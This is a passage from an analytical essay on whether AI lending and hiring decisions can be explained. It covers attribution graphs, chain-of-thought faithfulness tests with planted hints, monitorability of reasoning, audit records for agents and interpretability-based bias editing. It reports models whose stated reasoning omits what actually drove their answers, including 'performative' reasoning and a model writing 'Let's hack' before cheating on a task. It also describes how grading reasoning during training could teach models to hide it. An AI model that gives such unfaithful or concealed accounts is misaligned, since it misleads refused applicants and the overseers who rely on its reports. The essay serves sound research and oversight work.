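Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts, most of them short, and judged the results themselves, so the rate for loan files could be quite different. The published examples, including the diagnosis, all come from the successful quarter.

One cause of failure is that the features don't capture everything the model computes. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features reproduced the MLP layers' output with a normalized error of 21.7%. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement model built from features predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. Adding error nodes to cover the difference makes the two match exactly on a given prompt, but nobody can label an error node or trace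 what feeds into it. In one representative graph for the smaller model, about 61% of the influence on the output led back to words in the prompt, and the rest came in through error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal.

Attention is a more awkward gap for anyone who wants to explain decisions, because the graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and gave it three lettered options. It chose (B), 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature for "B" that was active on the right option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as right. A bank that asks a model to answer "(A) approve" or "(B) refuse" is using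 the same question format.

The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even though a decision can depend on something being absent. If the model refuses an applicant because nothing in her file suggested a guarantor, the relevant feature is one of tens of millions of inactive ones. Researchers can add it to the graph if they already suspect it matters.

The analysis also takes time. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained analyst can spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing it takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words. If a bank refused 1,000 applicants a month and spent two hours on each, it would need about 12 full-time analysts, before any testing. At the success rate above,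 about 750 of those applicants would still get no satisfactory answer.

Each graph also explains only one token. A model that writes "irregular income, recommend refusal" has produced several tokens, and its reasoning may contain thousands more. The prompt can be just as long, since one application may include a year of bank statements, and a graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it would need better methods, and perhaps help from AI, to handle texts of thousands of words. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) still lists small models and single next-token predictions among the field's main weaknesses.

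They also complain that results often come in a form nobody outside the field can use, such as a finding that layers 7 and 9 interact. For example, *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* maps where five models process symptoms, diseases and drugs, and finds that one of them, Llama 3.3-70B, processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. That might help an engineer decide where to look, but a patient couldn't use it.

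### Many circuits for one behavior

Better tools would fix some of these problems, but a study of very small networks suggests that one may remain, because several different explanations of the same computation can pass every test.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A lender might use XOR to flag a file when a salary appears in the tax return or the bank statement but not both. A program could do this in two ways that flag the same files. It could check that at least one document shows a salary and then that not both do. Or it could check for a salary in the tax return but not the bank statement, then the reverse, and flag the file if either check succeeds.

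The network was small enough for the researchers to search it exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that perform the whole task on their own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 candidate explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

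They also started from a possible algorithm and searched the network for units that behaved like its steps when someone intervened on them. This is a stricter form of the test Lindsey and colleagues used on the diagnosis. Two algorithms passed it perfectly, in 159 different places altogether. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one interpretation.

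This may not carry over to large language models. Networks trained on several tasks at once, up to four, had fewer explanations, and a language model learns far more tasks than that. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

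For many applicants, it wouldn't matter that several explanations fit the same model. All the explanations of the XOR network agree about which files it flags, so a counterfactual such as "with a salary in both documents, we would not have flagged your file" is true under all of them. It would matter if the explanations disagreed about a legally relevant step. Suppose one explanation of a lender's model has "mostly immigrant neighborhood" as an intermediate step, another has "neighborhood with many defaults", and both fit every output and every intervention. An inspector couldn't tell which concept the model used. Méloux and colleagues tested only logical steps, so nobody knows how often this would happen with concepts like these. Still, an account of the procedure "actually applied", in the words of the ruling in CK's case, may not always be unique if it goes beyond how the data affected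 the result.

### One factor or the whole account

To test whether a fact in the file, such as a postcode, affected a decision, a bank has always been able to change the fact and run the model again. Newer tools make it possible, in some cases, to test concepts that appear nowhere in the file. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the concept of preeclampsia inside a model, although the word was not in the prompt, and the answer changed. A researcher could likewise suppress the features for an applicant's nationality and see whether "irregular" becomes "regular". Others have already run experiments of this kind on hiring decisions.

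This requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic (2025) released its graph-drawing method as free software for popular open-weight models, which anyone can download. A bank that runs such a model on its own computers can therefore draw and test graphs, while one that rents a closed model over the internet generally cannot.

A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. If suppressing a concept changes the decision in a sensible way, the concept probably mattered, although researchers often have to push features well beyond their normal strength, and Ameisen and colleagues chose the layer where the effect was largest. If nothing changes, the concept may still have mattered, because the researchers may have missed some of the features that represent it or the model may have reached the same answer by another path. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths in almost every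 prompt they examined. They say that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only very modest evidence that it is safe. A bank that wants to write "your nationality played no part in this decision" would have to rely on similar negative evidence.

Nobody can yet list everything in a large language model that contributed to one decision, show that the list is complete, and explain it in a letter that an applicant can understand. European law doesn't require an account of every step, and American law requires only the principal reasons, so a bank could satisfy either with much less. But to call a reason principal, the bank has to know that nothing it failed to find had more influence. It can test every factor in a model with 20 inputs, but in a language model it can test only the concepts that someone has thought of or that a tool has happened to find.

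## Can a model's own account of its reasoning serve as the explanation?

A bank that uses a language model can have the model write the reasons for a refusal. This takes seconds, while an attribution graph takes an analyst an hour or two, and it works even with a closed model. The resulting paragraph is short and in plain words, but it may not describe the procedure "actually applied", which the ruling in CK's case requires.

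### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for those that follow. Suppose a model writes that a woman's invoices vary between €900 and €4,000 a month, and then recommends refusing her. The sentence about the invoices was part of the input when the model wrote the recommendation, so it could have affected the recommendation. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought like this before they answer.

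If the loan officer asks afterwards why the model recommended a refusal, the model writes its justification with the refusal already in the input, so the justification cannot have contributed to the refusal. It may still be correct, but the bank has little reason to assume so. The bank could give the model the same file marked "approved" and ask for the reasons again. If the model justifies the approval just as well, its justifications only show how someone could defend a decision.

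The reasons a model gives before its answer may not affect that answer either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that probed models' activations and found that some settled on an answer early but kept producing "performative" reasoning. The bank therefore also needs evidence that the chain of thought influenced the decision.

### Planted hints

Researchers can check a model's stated reason most easily when they already know what changed its answer, so they cause the change themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers where the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

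A bank could run this test on its own files. Suppose it takes 200 applications that its model approves and adds a remark to each saying that the branch manager would refuse the application. The model now refuses 50 of them, and 35 of its explanations give the manager's view as a reason, a disclosure rate of 70%. The other 15 applicants would get letters giving their income or invoices as the reason for refusal, although the model approved them before the bank added the remark.

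*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who biased prompts in 2023, for example by attributing an answer to an expert or marking answers in a pattern of positions. On several reasoning tasks, the models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their chains of thought did not mention it. These models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on two models trained to reason, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice exam questions. By Young's account, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so detail was not evidence of honesty.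 Further training that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure rates modestly and then stopped helping.

Young then ran the six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. They disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's size did little to predict it. The kind of hint mattered a lot (the lending examples are invented):

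| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate | A counterpart in a loan file |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | A note that the bank refused her last year |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | The branch manager's opinion |
| A data field in the question contains the answer | 69.9% | An old risk label left in the file |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | A remark that the quality check expects a refusal |
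| Someone got the answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | Data the bank had no right to hold |

The sixth kind of hint moved the hinted answer to the top of the list. Young left it out of this comparison because it rarely changed an answer. The two kinds of hint that models disclosed least are also the ones a bank would most often give by accident, since files ordinarily contain earlier refusals and colleagues' opinions.

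These percentages depend on the study and the scoring method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. When Young's scoring started with a keyword search, models disclosed the professor's opinion 97.3% of the time. The rate was 53.9%, the figure in the table, when another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the opinion. A model can evidently mention the professor and then argue for his answer as if it had reached it independently. Some switches may also be coincidences, because a model that is unsure between two answers can change its choice after any change in wording, and it then has nothing to disclose.

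The applicant normally gets the final answer, or a letter based on it, without the chain of thought. Young searched both texts for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. In a companion analysis of 10,506 cases, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that 55.4% acknowledged the hint only in the chain of thought and 0.5% only in the final answer. A bank that pasted the final answer into its letter would therefore often leave out a cause that appeared in its own records.

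### False or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats an incomplete explanation as a false one. Suppose the manager's remark leads the model to write at length about one late invoice, and that passage leads it to refuse. The chain of thought never mentions the manager, but the late invoice did help produce the refusal.

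The researchers worked mainly with three small models. The hint test classed at least 80% of these models' chains of thought as unfaithful. When the researchers replaced each of those with three dots and ran the model again, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the text had been contributing to it. A separate analysis found that part of a hint's effect passed through chains of thought that didn't mention the hint.

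They also sampled 128 answers to each question and calculated the chance of finding at least one disclosure among *k* of them:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers that switched to the hinted option, and *c* is the number of those that disclosed the hint. With the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% at *k* = 16 for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in a data field or visual mark.

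The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the applicant gets only one letter. If a model discloses a hint in 10 answers out of 100, the formula gives a 10% chance that a single answer discloses it and an 84% chance that at least one of 16 does. A bank could still use the method to search for reasons. It would sample 16 chains of thought, list every factor that appears in any of them, and then change each factor in the file to see which ones affect the decision.

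Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a chain of thought isn't proven unfaithful by leaving out a hint, and their experiments support that. But an incomplete explanation can still break the law, because an American lender may not omit a principal reason for a denial. If the bank would have approved the woman without the manager's remark, a letter that mentions only her late invoice omits a principal reason, even if every sentence in it is true.

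### When the text is informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by about 40 researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes the best-known case for using the chain of thought. In these models, information passes from earlier layers to later ones within a token, and it can get back to an earlier layer only through a token the model has written. The paper argues that a long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to go through the chain of thought. People can usually read that chain because models learn from human writing. Models often reason in writing even when a task doesn't require it, and some wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

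This argument is strongest for hard problems. A model that has to reconcile a year of bank statements with three loans and a tax return may need to write down intermediate results. A model choosing between "approve" and "refuse" after reading a one-page letter probably doesn't, and its chain of thought may have little to do with its choice. Many decisions the law covers are this easy.

Korbak and colleagues also had a different purpose: they want automated monitors to read chains of thought and flag signs of dangerous behavior, as one safeguard among several. A monitor that catches 70% of such behavior is useful, but if a bank's explanations give the real cause 70% of the time, 30% of refused applicants get a misleading letter.

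OpenAI has since measured when a model's chain of thought is informative. In its tests, a second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and answers a question such as whether a planted change affected the first model's answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that longer chains of thought generally made the monitor more accurate, and that monitors with access to them did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI has also published many of the tests for other developers to use.

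GPT-6 Astra is the most capable model OpenAI has broadly released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes this mostly to shorter and sometimes empty chains of thought, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

The gap did not close everywhere. In one set of tests, adding a patient's opinion to health questions shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave an "independent-looking rationale" for them. A doctor who read that rationale might mistake the patient's guess for a second opinion. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did on the same questions, which is an improvement in the text that patients read.

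Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so let the model take more steps without writing them out. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about whether Astra's own reasoning could be read than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes the ability to monitor models' reasoning as fragile and asks for standards to measure it.

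### How a legal duty could spoil the text

During reinforcement learning, automated graders score a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI tries to keep the graders from seeing the chain of thought. Suppose a grader deducted points whenever a lending model's reasoning mentioned the applicant's neighborhood. The model could avoid the penalty either by not using the neighborhood or by using it without mentioning it. Neither the grader nor anyone who later relied on the text could tell which had happened.

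Companies have broken this rule by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the outside group Redwood Research, confirms that graders saw the reasoning during some of OpenAI's training and adds that Anthropic made the same mistake. OpenAI found little sign of damage, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis.

A legal duty to disclose the chain of thought could create the same pressure. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend that developers show it to users, because companies might then train it to "look safe" and avoid legal trouble. If a bank had to send the text to every refused applicant, any awkward sentence could become evidence in a lawsuit. The model's supplier would then have a commercial reason to train such sentences away, which would make the explanations less likely to be true.

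### People rationalize too

A loan officer may refuse a woman because her accent irritates him and sincerely write that her income is too low. Regulators and courts have always had to deal with such letters, so it can seem unfair to hold models to a higher standard. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) lends this objection some support. It compares models' reasoning with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "fast thinking" in people, and finds it odd to set models problems that most people could not reason through without flaws. But the paper addresses whether models reason, not whether the reasons they give are the ones that led to their decisions.

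The American rule that lenders must give the reasons they actually considered also applies to a loan officer's letter. The officer often escapes the rule because his real reason is hard to prove, so the useful comparison is between the ways of finding out an officer's real reasons and a model's.

A lawyer can question the officer under oath about other applicants with the same income, or about an email he sent that afternoon. He was there, and he may remember, contradict himself or confess. Questioning the model only produces more text of the same kind, and a contradiction would show that one of its answers is wrong without showing which. The model is easier to examine in one respect, though, provided that somebody with access does it. An engineer can remove every trace of the woman's foreign background from her file and run the model again, whereas the officer can't forget that he has met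 her.

The officer also has a duty to tell the truth, and can lose his job or face prosecution for lying. This matters less than it seems to, because the bank is liable for the letter whoever drafted it. But the duty can also affect his decision, since he may approve the loan if he can't think of a respectable reason to refuse her. Training a model to produce respectable reasons might improve the reasons without changing its decisions.

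People can also hold an official to the reasons he gives. If he refuses a woman a loan because she earns less than €2,500 a month and then approves a man who earns €2,300, she can use his stated reason to challenge the refusal. A model's reason in one file isn't part of its input for the next, so it doesn't constrain the next decision. But the bank can check that reason against the model's other decisions. If the model approved 40 of the last 100 comparable applicants who earned less than €2,500, income can't be the whole reason. Since one model handles every application, the bank has one pattern of decisions to check instead of 30 officers' habits.

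So the comparison with people doesn't justify sending out a model's reasons unchecked. The officer's letter is some evidence of his reasons because others can question him about it. The bank has to test a model's reasons in a similar way, by rerunning altered files and comparing cases. Researchers who did this with hiring decisions found bias that the models' stated reasoning didn't mention.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

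Chains of thought are even less adequate as explanations when the model is an agent that works through many steps and uses other software. A lending agent might order a credit report, read twelve months of bank statements, look up the applicant's employer, ask the loan officer to approve a refusal, and then send the letter. If the credit agency returned the report of another woman with the applicant's name, the agent's reasoning could be entirely faithful and the refusal would still be a mistake.

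Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, conclude that compliance for such agents will probably depend on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes more than on presenting the chain of thought. They argue that legislators wrote the rules largely with systems and decisions in mind, "not a readable transcript of an agent's internal reasoning". For the refused woman, the records would help as follows:

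| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which statements and letters the agent received | Which of them affected the result |
| Tool calls | That the credit agency returned a report with a default from 2023 | How much the default counted |
| Approvals | That the officer clicked "approve" nine seconds after the request | What he considered |
| Outcomes | That the bank refused her | Whether it treated similar people alike |

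These records have an advantage over stated reasons because ordinary software can write them while the agent runs, so they don't depend on the model's description of its own work. She could spot the wrong credit report immediately.

But the right-hand column contains most of what the law requires the bank to explain. A list of inputs followed by a refusal would explain no more than Dun & Bradstreet's letter to CK did. An American lender would still have to pick the principal reasons from perhaps 400 recorded items.

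The bank can use its records to test whether the default caused the refusal. It can rerun the agent from the step where the credit report arrived, with and without the default in the report. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent may act differently each time, and one rerun proves little. If the agent refuses the applicant in 18 of 20 runs with the default and in 3 of 20 without it, the bank has a reason it can defend. The bank needs to have kept the exact version of the model and the instructions. It also needs the credit agency's original reply, because the agency may have corrected its data since.

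It should also keep the chain of thought, because the text can suggest which inputs to remove first. Developers have begun to examine whole sequences of steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had not covered, and added monitoring of the full sequence before restoring limited access.

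Syed and colleagues present their view as a reading of the law and report no test of it. They also note that the AI Act's oversight and transparency duties are easier to apply to one decision than to an agent that makes hundreds of linked ones, and that the authorities still have to clarify how these duties apply. A bank can't yet be sure whether it would have to explain to the woman only the final refusal, or also the step where its agent accepted a stranger's credit report.

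## Can looking inside a model expose discrimination that its stated reasons leave out?

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same CV under two names, Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). The candidate had about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military, and an engineering degree. The model recommended interviewing Williams, citing her transferable skills, although her experience was all in government. It rejected Baker, and one stated reason was that he had never worked at a modern tech company. Neither explanation mentioned race or sex.

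If Baker asked for reasons, an employer could send him the model's paragraph, and he could check it against his CV and find nothing false. He would need to know Williams's result to see the problem. Discrimination is a difference in how people are treated, so an explanation of one decision reveals it only if the trait appears among the reasons. An employer could give a counterfactual explanation, such as "with another name you would have been interviewed", but it chooses which changes to test and has no incentive to test that one.

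Removing names doesn't solve this, because other details can reveal ethnicity and gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) measured how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could infer both from anonymized CVs. When the CVs listed candidates' languages, the model scored 0.88 out of 1 for ethnicity and recognized Chinese, Malay and Tamil candidates almost every time. Without the languages, it scored 0.11. Its score for gender rose from 0.24 to 0.91 as the researchers restored activities and other lifestyle details. A rejection letter that gave "language skills" as the reason could therefore be faithful to the model's reasoning and still hide the role of ethnicity.

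### The hiring experiments

Karvonen and Marks tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four open-weight models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and Gemma-3 in two sizes). They used 111 real CVs from people in IT and changed only the name and pronouns to make Black, White, male and female versions of each. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

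With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and gaps in interview rates stayed around two percentage points or less. The researchers then made the prompt more like one an employer would write by adding the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. They sometimes also told the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Mistral's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11. With text from Meta's careers page, the commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "yes" or "no". The gap disappeared when the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, but came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10%.

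The largest gaps were about 12 points, and they always favored Black over White candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the gaps came from the careers page, which mentioned people "from all backgrounds", but the gaps were of similar size after they deleted the passages on diversity.

They then searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and by having GPT-4o read it, and found none. In one setting Claude 4 Sonnet, with its trained reasoning switched on, chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 points more often. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 CVs on which the decision changed with the name, and again found no mention of either. Chance could explain some of those changes, but not a gap that size in one direction. In the hint experiments, by contrast, the models' reasoning mentioned at least some of what had influenced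 their answers.

### Editing race and gender out

The researchers then tried to remove the two traits from the open-weight models' activations. They ran a separate set of synthetic profiles through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages as the "direction" for race or gender at that layer. At decision time, the edit moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

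$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \left(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\right) u_d$$

Here *v* is an activation, *u<sub>d</sub>* is the direction for trait *d*, ⟨*v*, *u<sub>d</sub>*⟩ is how far *v* lies along that direction, and *b<sub>d</sub>* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that White-associated names average 6 on the race direction and Black-associated names average 2. The midpoint is 4, so an applicant at 5.5 and another at 1 both move to 4, and the rest of their activations don't change.

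The edit cut the gaps to under one point in most settings and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the CV gave no name but listed an alumni network at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The researchers had computed the direction from other data, so this suggests that the models had inferred race from the college, though colleges also differ in prestige.

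The cost varied by model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates are for the realistic prompts:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

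Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to bias correction, which is hard to believe for the last row. Raising White candidates' acceptance rate to that of Black candidates lifts the average by half the gap, so even a 12-point race gap would explain only 6 of the 13.5 points. A gender gap might explain a few more. The edit probably also made the model less strict with everyone, which an employer would need to know before using it.

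### Where the method found less

Other attempts have worked less well. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied two much smaller models. One, Gemma 2B, favored White over Black university applicants by about 15 points, the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found. Instructions not to discriminate sometimes widened the gaps or made a model reject everyone. Editing the part of the activations that represented race cut Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. An edit built on admissions could be reused for hiring, but it could fail if the researchers changed the prompt's layout or stated the applicant's race outright. That could make it unreliable for employers, who often rewrite their prompts.

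In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma-2 models. They found a feature that was active on "African American" and also on cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they strengthened it, the share of patients the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening a feature for White identity changed the share by at most 9 points, and the models' written reasoning never mentioned race.

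Removing the bias was harder. In an artificial task where the smaller model had to invent a patient who abuses cocaine, it made the patient Black 88% of the time. Suppressing the feature cut this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes cut it only to 64%. When the models had to judge real patient notes, suppressing every race-related feature the researchers could find shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race did better in four of the five tasks and overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic notes the models' representation of race is mixed up with medical concepts, so removing one damages the other.

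The closest test on lending is *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England staff members writing in a personal capacity. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.3% of the White-named applications and 27.1% of the Black-named ones. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the White-named applicant and 10 the Black-named one, which is what chance would produce.

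Yet the two groups' activations diverged steadily through the layers and converged only at the last one. The researchers multiplied the average difference between the groups by up to 40 and added it to the activations for 32 White-named applicants the model had approved. At some layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Adding the difference between two groups of names of the same race had far less effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, the Black-named applicants were the vulnerable ones, and in a third, Llama 3.1, the method didn't work reliably. Sparse autoencoders did not find any feature for race.

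The paired files show that race had no measurable effect on the mortgage decisions, but the experiment also shows that this fairness could be fragile. An automated search found wordings of the instructions that opened a large racial gap without mentioning race, and retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion parameters also opened a large gap. A bank that adapts such a model to its own lending should therefore test it again afterwards.

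The same caution applies to edited models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that existing methods for removing more complicated traces of a trait leave it uncertain whether the trait is gone or only harder to recover.

### What such findings could prove

Discrimination law separates three questions: whether someone was treated worse because of a trait, whether a neutral rule hurt one group more, and whether there was a good enough reason for that rule. Looking inside the model helps answer each one in a different way.

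In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject people because of race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual test of cause as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Putting Williams's name on Baker's CV applies this test. Title VII protects everyone, so it applies even though the person who lost out was a White man.

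But such claims also generally require intent, and an employer that had told its model not to discriminate would say it had none. Baker could answer that the employer had handed the decision to a system that used race, and that if it kept the system after a test had exposed the gap, it did so knowingly. It is unsettled whether courts will accept that argument. In the EU, direct discrimination doesn't require intent, so the paired result would help him more there.

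Internal evidence could help him answer one defense. Names also suggest age and social class, so the employer might say that the model reacted to something other than race. That defense would be weaker if editing only the race direction turned the rejection into an invitation, though a direction computed from names may also partly reflect age and class. Showing only that the model represents race would prove very little. A loan officer who notices an applicant's race but gives it no weight hasn't discriminated, and on the paired evidence, neither has the mortgage model.

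A claim about effects needs the results for real applicants. Under a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines, a group's selection rate raises suspicion if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer interviewed 45% of one group and 34% of another, the ratio would be 0.76 and it would have to defend its method. No one has to open the model to calculate this. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

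In lending, by contrast, the CFPB has removed the effects test from Regulation B, so a refused borrower who relies on that rule has to show that the lender treated her differently. This makes evidence about how the model used her file more important.

An employer accused of using a criterion with discriminatory effects can still argue that the job requires it. Internal analysis might, in principle, help test that argument. If a model favored Mandarin speakers for a job with Chinese customers, researchers could edit ethnicity out of the model and check whether it still favored Mandarin speakers. But Ahsan and Wallace's findings would make it hard for an expert to promise that the edit had removed ethnicity and left the language skill intact.

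Being unable to explain a model can also hurt the employer. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that it doesn't discriminate. However, a single rejected applicant can rarely collect the figures needed to show such a disparity.

### Is the edit itself lawful?

Editing race out of a hiring model is legally risky for an American employer because the edit is itself based on race. Title VII bans adjusting the scores of employment-related tests on the basis of race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam because of the racial makeup of those who passed. A rejected applicant could argue that the same principle applies to the edit. It moves Black-named and White-named applicants in opposite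 directions along an axis defined by race, and some people lose interviews as a result. With the edit, Mistral accepted about seven fewer candidates in every hundred.

On the other view, the edit is closer to blacking out names. It applies one formula to everyone, can be applied without knowing anyone's race, and leaves all applicants at the same point instead of giving some of them extra credit. *Ricci* also lets employers consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

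The second argument seems better to me for what Karvonen and Marks did, because they fixed the edit in advance, on synthetic profiles, and aimed to treat identical CVs equally. It would be much weaker for an employer that kept adjusting the edit until equal shares of each group got through. Using synthetic profiles also avoids part of a problem in Europe, where the GDPR tightly restricts the use of real people's data on ethnic origin. No court appears to have decided the question.

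### When paired applications are enough

Karvonen and Marks found the gaps by swapping names, without looking inside any model. They also tried to use internal features to predict which models would be biased in realistic settings, but the results were suggestive but inconclusive.

Paired testing is also easy to scale up. Gao and colleagues sent 24,024 pairs of profiles to each of 14 models, changing only the names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

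$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the names had made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements would have split about evenly. Among models released since 2024, nine favored Black names by up to 3 points, four showed no clear gap, and none significantly favored White names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models preferred women when given Japanese CVs, and that telling them to ignore name and gender didn't remove the preference.

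A single pair proves little, though. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues ran 572 unchanged CVs through two recent OpenAI models seven times. On average, 18% of the top-five shortlist changed from run to run for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% for GPT-6 Luna. Adding a name or a stated gender, ethnicity or origin changed the shortlists about as much as running the models again, and had no significant effect on scores or ranks. Baker would need many runs under each name before he could attribute a difference to the name.

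Paired tests suffice when a tester can swap the trait cleanly and run the employer's actual prompt often enough. A bare prompt isn't a substitute, since Mistral looked fair until the careers page was added. Paired tests work less well when the trait shows throughout the CV, in languages, clubs and career breaks, because nobody can write the CV a different person would have had. With such a CV, a tester can at least try editing the model's internals.

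Looking inside a model can also help developers find where a bias comes from. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared models before and after the training that adapts them to human preferences. Across 29 models, the adapted ones selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often. These effects were much smaller before that training. In the one model family with public training data, disability came up least in the safety material, and the training had shifted the models' internal treatment of disability least favorably.

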